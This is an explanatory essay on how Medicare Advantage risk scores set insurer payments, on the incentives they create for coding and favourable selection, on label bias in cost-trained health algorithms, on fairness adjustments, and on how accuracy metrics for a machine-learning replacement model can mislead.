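# Optimising AI for Medicare Risk Scores Instead of Patients' Health

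## How a risk score decides what an insurer is paid

Medicare is the public health insurance of the United States for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with disabilities. Members can choose traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the cover and the government pays it a fixed sum per member, however much care the member uses. About 34.9 million people, 55 per cent of those eligible, were in Medicare Advantage in 2025, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the yearly status report from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment. MedPAC projects that these insurers will receive $615 billion in 2026.

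The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the programme, scales the payment for each member by a risk score. The score is a prediction of the member's cost relative to an average of 1.0, and it depends largely on diagnoses that the insurer itself reports.

AI can be used both to calculate risk scores and to find the diagnoses that feed into them. In *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026) trained a model that predicts members' costs more accurately than the official formula does. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a briefing from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes how insurers search medical records for diagnoses missing from the original claims, sometimes with AI tools. Because of how the payment works, an accurate cost forecast and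 a higher score are both worth money to somebody, even if patients get no healthier.

### Why a flat payment rewards avoiding the sick

Paying insurers a fixed sum gives them a reason to avoid unnecessary care, because they keep whatever they do not spend. A doctor who earns a fee for every scan, by contrast, has a reason to order more. MedPAC's *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (2026) finds that Medicare Advantage gives insurers strong incentives to coordinate care and cut unnecessary services, and estimates that they spend 15 to 18 per cent less on medical services than traditional Medicare would have spent on their members.

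If CMS paid insurers a flat $12,000 a year for every member, an insurer would keep $9,000 for a member who used $3,000 of care and lose $28,000 on one who used $40,000. The surest way to make money would be to enrol healthy people, and an insurer could do that without turning anyone away. CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024) gives the example of a plan that charges high copayments for specialist visits, so people who need specialists go elsewhere. An insurer known for treating serious illness well would attract costly members and lose money on them, and a plan with only the costliest members would struggle to survive.

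From 1985 to 1999, Medicare adjusted its payments to private plans only for characteristics such as age, sex and eligibility for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. These characteristics explained about 1 per cent of the variation in individual members' costs. Medicare expected to save money by paying the plans 5 per cent less than the traditional programme's average cost, but healthier people joined the plans, and the scheme raised Medicare's total spending. In 1997 Congress told Medicare to take members' health into account when setting payments.

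Medicare's first version of the formula, in 2000, counted only diagnoses from hospital admissions. An insurer whose doctors kept patients out of hospital therefore appeared to have healthier members and received less money for them, an unintended penalty for good care. CMS calls the reliance on hospital diagnoses that model's major shortcoming, and since 2004 the formula has also counted diagnoses from outpatient visits.

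Risk adjustment changes each payment according to the member's predicted cost. It is supposed to make sick and healthy members equally attractive to insurers. If CMS pays $40,000 each for people who will cost $40,000 on average, an insurer has no reason to avoid them. The prediction has to be right for the groups an insurer might enroll, not for each person, so CMS judges its model mainly by the ratio of predicted to actual spending within large groups.

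Where the formula mispredicts a group's costs, insurers again have a reason to prefer some members over others. Favourable selection means enrolling people who cost less than their risk scores predict. It can happen without any scheme by the insurer. One possible cause MedPAC lists is that people differ in how readily they use care, for reasons unrelated to their health. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 47 per cent of the largest group of traditional Medicare members have no diagnosis that counts towards the score. The formula predicts these people's costs from age and sex alone and overpredicts them by 46 per cent on average, which leaves plenty of room for favourable selection.

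### From diagnosis codes to a payment

The calculation begins when a doctor or hospital records a patient's conditions at a visit, using codes from a standard list of about 74,000. The insurer then passes the codes to CMS. A code counts only if it comes from a face-to-face encounter with an eligible provider and the medical record supports it. Insurers can add to the codes on ordinary claims through health risk assessments (questionnaires or home visits) and chart reviews (searches of existing records).

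CMS then sorts the codes into 266 groups called hierarchical condition categories, or HCCs. Only 115 of the groups affect payment, and those 115 contain only about a tenth of all codes. CMS leaves out conditions that do little to predict next year's costs, such as a sprained wrist, and conditions that doctors diagnose or code too variably, such as osteoarthritis. These figures are for V28, the version of the model that CMS phased in from 2024 and has used in full since 2026. Unrelated diseases each add to the payment, but the categories are "hierarchical" because, to avoid double counting, only the most severe disease in a related family counts. If a man has codes for both a heart attack and unstable angina, the insurer is paid extra only for the heart attack.

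Each paying category carries a weight, and the weights come from people who are not in Medicare Advantage at all. CMS takes the diagnoses that members of traditional Medicare had in 2018 and what Medicare spent on them in 2019, and fits a linear regression:

predicted spending = amount for age and sex + amount for each HCC + amounts for certain combinations

The amount for a condition is the extra spending associated with it in the following year, other factors being equal. CMS estimates these amounts from traditional Medicare because it has complete diagnosis and spending data there. It divides each amount by the average predicted spending, $10,402.34, to get a weight. Heart failure has a weight of 0.360, or about $3,745 a year, for an older person who lives at home and has no Medicaid cover. Other sets of weights apply to people in nursing homes, people with disabilities and people who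 also have Medicaid. Some pairs of diseases, such as diabetes and heart failure, carry an additional weight because having both costs more than the sum of the two. People living at home also receive a further supplement for having many paying conditions, starting at five.

CMS does not allow any category to have a negative weight, because it does not want to penalise doctors for recording what they find. An additional, unrelated diagnosis can therefore only raise a member's score or leave it unchanged.

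The sum of the weights is the raw score, and CMS makes two corrections to it. Scores in traditional Medicare drift upwards in the years after the model is fitted, so CMS divides by a normalisation factor, 1.067 in 2026, to bring the average there back to 1.0. It then takes off 5.9 per cent to allow for differences in coding. What remains is multiplication:

yearly payment = base rate × (sum of weights ÷ 1.067) × 0.941

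MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2025) describes how bidding sets the base rate. An insurer bids the amount it would accept to cover a member of average health. CMS compares the bid with a benchmark of between 95 and 115 per cent of expected traditional Medicare spending in the county, plus a bonus for plans with high quality ratings. If the bid is below the benchmark, the bid becomes the base rate, and the insurer also gets a rebate of 50 to 70 per cent of the difference, which it must use for extra benefits such as dental care or lower premiums. If the bid is above the benchmark, the benchmark becomes the base rate, and members pay the difference as a premium.

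The 5.9 per cent reduction adjusts for coding intensity, not cheating. Coding intensity is how fully a person's conditions appear as diagnosis codes, whether or not the codes are correct. Doctors in traditional Medicare need only enter the codes that support the service they are billing for, but insurers in Medicare Advantage gain from having every condition on file. Because the weights are based on traditional Medicare's sparser records, fuller records produce overpayment even if every code is correct.

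In a hypothetical group of 100 people in traditional Medicare, ten have a disease that raises their yearly cost from $10,000 to $12,000, but only five have it recorded. The 95 people without the code include the other five who are ill, so their average cost is about $10,105. If an insurer enrols an identical group and correctly records all ten cases, it receives $12,000 for each of the ten and $10,105 for each of the other 90. That is about $1,029,500 for people who will cost $1,020,000. The payment is too high because it counts the extra cost of the five unrecorded cases twice, once in the baseline for people without the code and once through the codes.

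For this reason, Congress requires CMS to reduce Medicare Advantage risk scores by at least 5.9 per cent. CMS is allowed to reduce them further but, as MedPAC notes, has never done so.

### A worked example

KFF illustrates the formula with a fictional patient, Mr Smith. He is 73, lives at home, and received treatment last year for type 2 diabetes and heart failure. His plan gets $12,000 a year for an average member. In one version, the plan records the same diagnoses that traditional Medicare would. In the other, a chart review shows that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity.

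| | Coded as in traditional Medicare | Morbid obesity added |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 70–74 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Diabetes and heart failure together | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Morbid obesity | none | 0.186 |
| **Raw score** | **1.034** | **1.220** |
| After dividing by 1.067 | 0.969 | 1.143 |
| After the 5.9% deduction | 0.912 | 1.076 |
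| **Yearly payment** | **$10,943** | **$12,911** |

(KFF's text prints the heart failure weight as 0.336, but its total of 1.034 works only with 0.360, the figure in the table of weights that CMS (2023) published.)

The extra code raises the payment by $1,968 a year, or 18 per cent. The plan in the left-hand column did nothing to inflate its scores, but the deduction still cost it about $686, because the 5.9 per cent applies to every insurer. To earn that money back, it would have to record more codes. The deduction corrects for heavy coding on average, but each insurer still has as much reason to code heavily as before, and can perhaps justify it more easily.

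Upcoding means recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, to raise payment. It can be lawful, such as searching a chart for a condition the patient really has, or fraudulent, such as reporting a condition the patient does not have. Mr Smith's plan is acting lawfully. MedPAC lists both fuller documentation and fraudulent data among the reasons insurers' scores run high, and says the available data are often not enough to distinguish the causes. The distinction matters less for public spending than in court, because Medicare pays more either way. Coding intensity and favourable selection, whatever their causes, are the two pricing errors that account for the $76 billion by which MedPAC expects payments in 2026 to exceed the cost of the same people in traditional Medicare.

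### Health, need, spending and recorded risk

In the example, Mr Smith's score rose by 18 per cent and nothing else about him changed. This shows that four quantities need not change together, although people treat them as one in everyday talk about "sicker" and "healthier" members.

His health is how well he is, including whether he can climb the stairs and how long he is likely to live. His need for care is the treatment that would do him some good. These differ because a person can be very ill with a disease that medicine can do little for, or quite well thanks to a drug he must keep taking. Spending is what Medicare or the insurer pays for the care he actually gets. A man with heart failure who never sees a cardiologist may have great need and low spending, and an unnecessary repeat scan raises spending. Recorded risk is the number that the formula produces from his codes. The chart review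 changed only his recorded risk. It might lead to treatment for his obesity, which could change the other three, but the payment does not depend on that.

The target is the goal, here patients' health. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the target. The label is the quantity that a predictive model learns to predict, which in the CMS model is next year's spending. Spending becomes a proxy for health or need when someone treats it as a measure of either, and recorded risk is a proxy for spending. Although no two of these quantities are the same, each substitution is reasonable on average, because ill people tend to need more care, cost more and have more diagnosis codes.

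Spending is a defensible prediction target for setting payments, because CMS needs to know how much an insurer's members are likely to cost and could not work that out even from a perfect prediction of their wellbeing. CMS says the model's primary goal is to predict costs accurately across large groups. Problems arise when people treat the score as a measure of how ill a population is, or assume that an improvement in the score, or in predicting it, is an improvement in care.

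### Two optimisers

Two parties influence the risk score, and they have different aims. CMS sets the weights, using a linear regression to bring predicted spending as close as possible to actual spending, and then checks the fit within groups. Its main aim is to forecast spending well, but it accepts some limits on accuracy. It keeps discretionary diagnoses out of the payment model even though this can reduce predictive power, and it accepts the ban on negative weights for the sake of doctors' incentives.

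The insurer takes the weights as given and works on the codes. What it gains from a member in a year is roughly

base rate × risk score − cost of the member's care − cost of administration

and it can improve the result by spending less or by scoring higher. With $1,968 at stake on one diagnosis, a search of Mr Smith's chart is worth paying for if it costs less than that multiplied by the chance of finding something. Software that makes the search cheaper makes more charts worth searching. Some of the proceeds reach members: KFF notes that higher payments let plans offer more dental, vision and hearing cover, and that they can also go to profit or advertising, within a legal minimum for the share of revenue spent on claims.

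Neither objective includes health. Health does affect the insurer's objective indirectly, because a member who stays out of hospital costs less, and this is the main argument for fixed payments. It can also affect the insurer's income through the quality bonus, worth about $16 billion in 2026, but MedPAC considers the ratings behind the bonus inadequate for judging the care that members can expect. The risk score works against both incentives. If Mr Smith lost enough weight that he no longer met the definition of morbid obesity, his insurer would eventually lose the $1,968, and it would come out ahead only if his care became cheaper by more than that. A perfectly accurate formula would make the two amounts equal on average, so the insurer would typically neither gain nor lose money from such a recovery.

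Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems optimise for it. AI researchers call it specification gaming when an AI system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted.

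## What the model is trained to predict: spending in place of health

The commercial tools that hospitals use to rank patients by risk are usually trained to predict spending, as CMS's formula is. A model that predicts spending well reproduces differences in how ill people are and also in how much care they manage to get.

### Need multiplied by access

As a rough approximation,

spending = need × access

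where need is the yearly cost of the care that would do a patient some good, and access is the fraction of that care she actually receives. The equation ignores unnecessary treatment and differences in price.

Suppose Ann and Beth have equally severe heart failure and diabetes, and each needs $20,000 of care a year. Ann lives near a hospital and gets 90 per cent of the care she needs, so Medicare spends $18,000 on her. Beth lives two hours away by bus, misses appointments and gets 60 per cent, so Medicare spends $12,000 on her. If average spending is $10,000, a model that predicts both amounts exactly gives Ann a score of 1.8 and Beth 1.2. A hospital that offers extra nursing to everyone who scores above 1.5 would offer it to Ann but not to Beth.

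More data would not help Beth, because the model has no prediction error left to remove. For any patient,

prediction − need = (prediction − spending) + (spending − need)

Training shrinks the first bracket. The second depends only on the choice of label, and it stays the same however good the model becomes.

A model that predicts spending less accurately can even come closer to need. A cruder model that uses only the two women's diagnoses might predict $15,000 for each. That is $3,000 off each woman's spending, but it correctly ranks them as equally ill. Adding their distance from the hospital can reduce the model's error on spending to zero, but its typical (root-mean-square) error on need then rises from $5,000 to about $5,800.

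In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) say designers should exclude an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Distance from a hospital would meet that test if remote patients cost less than others with the same diagnoses but were sicker.

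### An algorithm that ranked patients by cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the founding study of this problem, examined a commercial algorithm that large health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. The hospital in the study automatically qualified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

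The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. All of them had insurance, and 29 per cent were in Medicare. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, to predict each patient's total cost in the next year. It did not use race as an input.

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on access to a doctor, but laboratory results also support the finding that Black patients were sicker. At any given score, they had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The gap in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a difference of about 30 per cent in mortality.

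Black and White patients with the same score, however, had nearly equal costs. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The algorithm therefore predicted costs, as its makers had trained it to do, about equally well for both groups. The disparity arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine the cause of these differences from their data, but they point to earlier research on transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

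The researchers then trained three new models with the same inputs and method, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest in data kept out of training. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
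| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of these labels is a reasonable measure of who might benefit from the programme. The three models select groups with fairly similar shares of cost and illness, but the proportion of Black patients almost doubles from the first row to the last.

The paper also gives a larger figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, from a simulation. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This rise measures how large the bias was, and none of the labels the researchers tried produced one as large.

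Doctors could correct the algorithm, but they did so very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the single-hospital analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Under the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label cut that excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

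The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy, because the programme ought to go to the people it would help most, and they are not always the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the two groups are the same because estimating how much each patient would benefit is much harder than predicting illness. A count of conditions would have another drawback as a label for Medicare payments, because insurers supply the diagnoses.

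### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

Two of the researchers generalised this argument in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021), where A is the label and B is the target. They argue that algorithms trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias on a larger scale, and that this mechanism differs from other kinds of algorithmic bias and is harder to detect.

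The hospital case shows why this kind of error is hard to detect. If a model does badly for a group because the training data contain too few of its members, comparing predictions with outcomes will usually expose the errors. A model that predicts cost can pass this test for every group, because the spending data used to check it have the same distortion as the data used to train it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* concludes that the hospital algorithm would have passed the conventional tests of validity. Revealing the problem required a separate measure of health, which Obermeyer and colleagues had only because they could link the scores to medical records and laboratory results.

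Eran Tal calls the general problem target specification bias, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A tool's designers turn the target a doctor has in mind into something slightly different that they can measure, and accuracy figures then describe the designers' version. Tal argues that better data or a better model cannot resolve this unless developers also change how they evaluate accuracy and report it to decision-makers.

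Later researchers have looked for technical tools to help with this problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a metric called AEquity and tests it on claims data with the same three labels. It reports that AEquity could identify the least biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) developed a method that corrects for both errors in the label and the effects of past treatment, provided the user knows the size of the label's errors. In the published version of their paper, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues return to the hospital case and examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a cost model selects. These tools are useful, but somebody still has to measure health, because AEquity compares existing labels and the correction depends on knowing how far the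 proxy is from the target.

### Whether cost is the right label for a payment

An economist could reasonably object that cost is the correct label for CMS, because CMS is deciding how much to pay, whereas the hospital was deciding whom to help. If Ann's care costs $18,000 and Beth's costs $12,000, the insurer needs those amounts. If CMS instead paid $20,000 for each of them because that is what they need, the insurer could provide the same care as before and keep $2,000 of Ann's payment and $8,000 of Beth's.

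Zink and Rose (2020) note in *Fair regression for health care spending* that underpaying insurers for a group gives them a reason to keep its members away. A formula that departed from cost to track health more closely could therefore bring back the problem that risk adjustment is supposed to solve.

This objection is right about one of the payment's two purposes. CMS has to cover what a patient will cost insurers so that they are willing to take her. But the payment is also the budget for her future care, and past spending is a poor guide to what that budget should be if she has been going without care she needs. A payment of $12,000 for Beth covers the care she has been getting while missing appointments. If her insurer arranged transport and raised her access to 90 per cent, it would spend $6,000 more and receive no extra payment that year. It would save money overall only if the additional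 care prevented something more expensive.

CMS's formula predicts the same cost for Ann and Beth, because it gives the same score to any two people with the same diagnoses, age, sex and eligibility. The hospital algorithm could distinguish heavy users of care from light ones because its inputs included each patient's past costs. If half the people with these women's codes are like Ann and half are like Beth, CMS's formula predicts $15,000 for each. An insurer then makes $3,000 on Beth because the payment exceeds her spending, but the payment is still $5,000 less than she needs.

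Poor access can also lower the payment itself. If Beth never sees anyone about her heart, her insurer gets no money for heart failure.

### Adjusting Medicare's formula for unequal access

The same pattern appears in Medicare data. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, studied 4.4 million people aged 65 and over in traditional Medicare. They built a close imitation of the pre-V28 CMS formula, used it to predict people's 2019 spending from their 2018 diagnoses, and compared average predicted spending with average actual spending in each racial and ethnic group.

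| Group | Average spending | Prediction minus spending | Extra payment to reach the access-based target |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | −$448 | $300 |
| Asian or other Pacific Islander | $5,868 | +$1,513 | $604 |
| Black | $7,734 | +$691 | $518 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | +$1,088 | $513 |
| Non-Hispanic White | $8,557 | −$129 | no target |

On this evidence, the formula already pays insurers more than the observed cost of Black, Hispanic and Asian members, so the hospital result does not imply that Medicare underpays insurers for these groups. Reitsma and colleagues think barriers to access are the likely reason these groups use less care and so have low spending.

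The last column is their estimate of the amount that would make up for those barriers. They fitted a regression to White members only, using age, sex, county, the number of paying conditions and whether the person first qualified for Medicare through disability. They then used it to predict what members of the other groups would have cost if they had used care as White members do. For Black members, the predicted cost is $1,209 more than Medicare spent. The existing formula covers $691 of that, which leaves $518.

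The estimate assumes that any difference in spending between people who match on those few characteristics comes from access. This is a strong assumption, because some of the difference could come from health differences that the characteristics miss, or from unnecessary care among White members. For American Indian and Alaska Native members, the target is still $148 below what Medicare actually spent, which is odd for a figure meant to compensate for poor access. Reitsma and colleagues also acknowledge that if doctors underdiagnose minority patients, the true gaps are larger than the estimates. They offer the targets as a test of the method and leave the choice of real ones to public consultation. They also tried a simpler target that added $417, or 5 per cent of average spending, for each member of the four minority groups. They modelled it on the bonus that CMS pays to plans with high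 quality ratings.

They tested two ways of reaching the targets. In the first, constrained regression, they fit the weights to predict spending as well as possible while making each group's average payment hit its target and keeping total payments the same. Race is not an input. The method raises the weights of conditions that are more common in the minority groups, so the payment for a White member with one of those conditions also rises. The second method, postprocessing, leaves the weights unchanged, but adds a fixed sum for every member of a minority group and subtracts one for every White member.

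Neither method made the formula noticeably less accurate. The original regression explained 12.7 per cent of the variation in individual spending (its R-squared), and the adjusted versions explained 12.6 or 12.7 per cent. The average error, $8,359 per person, rose by at most $21. Individual costs vary so widely that moving a few hundred dollars from one group to another barely changes either measure. CMS therefore has almost no reason to prefer one of these formulas over another on predictive accuracy, even though they distribute money quite differently.

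*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that popular mathematical fairness constraints often harm the people they are meant to protect, and can leave every group worse off. The constraints in the Medicare study are sums of money, so they avoid some of the problems of requiring equal error rates, but they don't guarantee that anyone gets more care. An extra $518 makes a Black member more profitable to enrol. Insurers might compete for such members by offering them better benefits, but they could also keep the money.

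Reitsma and colleagues did not model how insurers would respond to a new formula. Fairness research in machine learning tends to ignore strategic behaviour, according to Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). In their policy brief, *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025), Reitsma and colleagues say that a new formula would need other measures alongside it to stop insurers' responses from weakening its effect on care.

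### When an accurate prediction harms the patient

Training a model to predict survival instead of spending would bring its label much closer to what patients want, but using it could still harm them. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that when a hospital uses survival predictions to decide whom to treat, patients can end up worse off while the predictions appear as good as before, or better.

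In one example, a medical centre wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because the side effects are unpleasant. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they don't get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the patients who gain nothing and denies treatment to those who would have benefited.

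In an invented example, there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Sixty of those with slow tumours survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The new policy therefore causes 20 more people to die within six months. A standard measure of a model's performance is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 before the change to 0.71 after it, because the patients predicted to do badly now do even worse.

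The proof covers a deliberately simple case:

- Patients either get a treatment or do not, and differ in one two-valued characteristic, such as fast or slow tumour growth.
- Before the model arrives, doctors treat everybody or nobody. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, so that one group's treatment changes.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

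If the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of survival, reserving it for patients with a good prognosis cannot lower the model's AUC. The policy does harm if doctors used to treat everyone and the patients who lose the treatment were benefiting from it. Neither result depends on how well the model performed on historical data, so a successful validation study does not rule out this harm.

A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors start giving a preventive drug to people with a high predicted risk of heart attack, and the drug works, many of the predicted heart attacks never occur. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

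A different check, calibration, tests whether 40 per cent of the patients given a 40 per cent chance of survival do survive. The model in the radiotherapy example would fail this check, since only 20 per cent of the fast-tumour group now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes. Either it changed no patient's treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. Good calibration both before and after is therefore a sign that the model was useless for deciding whom to treat.

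The proof assumes that doctors treat either everyone or no one, which is rarely true in real hospitals, but researchers describe similar risks in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model used to rule patients out of ECMO, a form of life support that oxygenates the blood outside the body, if their chance of survival is below 10 per cent. If people who have had stem-cell transplants are excluded, their survival may get worse because they don't receive ECMO. The hospital would also fail to notice if improvements in ECMO had made it worthwhile for them.

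*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. The patients then die, as predicted, so nobody can find out whether the predictions were wrong.

Medicare's payment formula differs from these cases because doctors do not use it to decide whom to treat. Its weights also come from traditional Medicare, so they are not directly affected when Medicare Advantage insurers withhold care. The danger is greater when an insurer or hospital trains a cost model on its own claims and uses it to allocate care. Beth's low spending would give her a low score, which would keep her out of the programme. Her spending the next year would probably be low again, so the model would look accurate each time.

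In the preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers, withholding it from others, and comparing how the two groups' patients fare.

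## What a gain in accuracy does and does not buy

CMS's formula leaves almost nine tenths of the variation in members' yearly costs unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues built a machine-learning model called Franklin to replace it. Ezekiel Emanuel, one of the researchers, told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that Franklin is "three times more accurate" than the existing formula. It is 2.5 per cent more accurate when measured by its average error in dollars. Both figures come from the same test but use different measures of accuracy.

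### Four measures of accuracy

R-squared of cost compares a model's squared errors with the errors from predicting the average cost for everybody:

R-squared = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average)

An R² of 0 means that the model does no better than predicting the average cost for everyone, and 1 means that every prediction is exact. Because R² is based on squared errors, it gives enormous weight to a few very expensive people. In *A critical review of the use of R2 in risk equalization research*, van de Ven and van Kleef (2024) point out that an error of a million euros for one person counts as much as errors of a thousand euros each for a million people.

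Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors in dollars, whether the predictions are too high or too low. One error of $1 million counts as much as a thousand errors of $1,000.

R-squared of log cost applies the R-squared formula to the logarithms of costs, so the size of an error depends on the ratio of predicted to actual cost. Predicting $400 for someone who costs $100 counts as the same size of error as predicting $40,000 for someone who costs $10,000.

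A predictive ratio is a group's total predicted cost divided by its total actual cost. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so a group can have a ratio of 1 even when the predictions for individuals are far off.

Suppose a model predicts $3,000 for Carl, who costs $500, and $30,000 for Dora, who costs $100,000. A new model predicts $500 for Carl and still predicts $30,000 for Dora.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
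|---|---|---|---|
| Squared errors, in millions | 4,906 | 4,900 | −0.1% |
| Absolute errors | $72,500 | $70,000 | −3% |
| Squared errors in log cost | 4.66 | 1.45 | −69% |
| Predictive ratio for the pair | 0.33 | 0.30 | further from 1 |

The predictive ratio gets worse because the old overprediction for Carl was offsetting a little of the underprediction for Dora.

For a payment formula, the errors that matter most are the ones an insurer can foresee. Much of the variation in costs comes from accidents and new illnesses that nobody can predict, so insurers can't profit from it by choosing their members. Partly for this reason, Van de Ven and van Kleef argue that R-squared is a poor measure of the incentive to select members. Nobody knows the highest R-squared a formula could achieve. Studies of data from the 1970s suggested that about 20 to 25 per cent of the variation was predictable, but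 Dutch payment formulas have since explained 30 to 35 per cent, and one of those still underpaid insurers for chronically ill people.

Van de Ven and van Kleef prefer to measure the average overpayment or underpayment, in money, for groups that the formula does not use, such as people with a chronic illness. They think this works better than a predictive ratio. A group with a ratio of 1.3 and average costs of €1,000 brings an insurer €300 per person, while a group with a ratio of 1.1 and average costs of €4,000 brings €400.

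### How Franklin makes its predictions

Franklin predicts the following year's costs from the same inputs as CMS's formula: age, sex and one year's diagnosis codes. Shenfeld and colleagues took a random fifth of the people in traditional Medicare in 2018 and 2019, and kept the 4,176,666 who were 65 or over, lived at home, and had neither Medicaid cover nor end-stage kidney disease.

The first step turns each diagnosis code into an embedding, a list of 50 numbers. Codes that tend to occur together in claims get similar lists. An algorithm then sorts the embeddings into 250 clusters, which replace CMS's condition categories. No doctor defines the clusters, but most make medical sense. For example, one contains five codes for obesity and another contains 12 for abdominal pain.

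Each person's score for each cluster is then the similarity between the cluster's centre and the closest of their codes. One code can therefore count towards several clusters. CMS's formula leaves out about nine tenths of all codes, but Franklin uses nearly all of them.

Boosted decision trees predict each person's cost from the 250 scores, age and sex. A decision tree sorts people into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is over 80 or has a high score for the obesity cluster, and predicts one value for each group. Boosting builds the trees one at a time, training each to predict the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. Unlike CMS's formula, this method allows a diagnosis to lower a person's predicted cost.

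Shenfeld and colleagues left out people who died, because allowing for deaths would have required further modelling choices. This removed many expensive cases. Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?*, found that whether a person died in a given year explained 15.1 per cent of the variation in Medicare costs, while the HCC score explained 11.0 per cent. Franklin's results were consistent when the researchers included people who died, but the headline figures come from a somewhat easier task than the one CMS faces, since insurers must pay for care in their members' last months.

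### Better predictions for cheap members

The researchers compared the two models on 851,441 people whose data they had kept out of training.

| | CMS's formula | Franklin |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared of log cost | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| R-squared of cost | 0.110 | 0.121 |
| Mean absolute error | $7,409 | $7,223 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual rank | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Share of the cheapest fifth correctly identified | 35% | 60% |
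| Share of the costliest fifth correctly identified | 44% | 47% |

The "three times" claim comes from the first row. Penn LDI adds that tests on data from 2022 and 2023 confirmed Franklin's advantage.

Most of the improvement is among people with low costs. Those in the lowest-cost fifth each cost less than $414 in the year. CMS's formula cannot distinguish them from most other people without a condition that raises payment, because it uses only their age and sex. Within that fifth, the correlation between predicted and actual cost rank was 0.08 for CMS's formula and 0.59 for Franklin, which can use codes for minor complaints such as urinary infections.

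Much of the cost of the most expensive patients comes from hospital admissions. Only some people with a given set of diagnoses are admitted in any one year, and codes, age and sex are not enough to predict which ones. This is why the R-squared for cost and the mean error hardly changed.

The comparison on log cost also favours Franklin, because the researchers trained it to predict log cost. CMS's regression was built to predict dollars, although the researchers recalibrated its scores for the test. Van de Ven and van Kleef also warn that converting log predictions back into money for payment can introduce serious errors. Franklin needed a separate calibration step for this conversion. After that step, its predictive ratio was within about 3 per cent of 1 in each decile of predicted risk, as was CMS's. Shenfeld and colleagues note that any risk adjustment model can achieve this with calibration.

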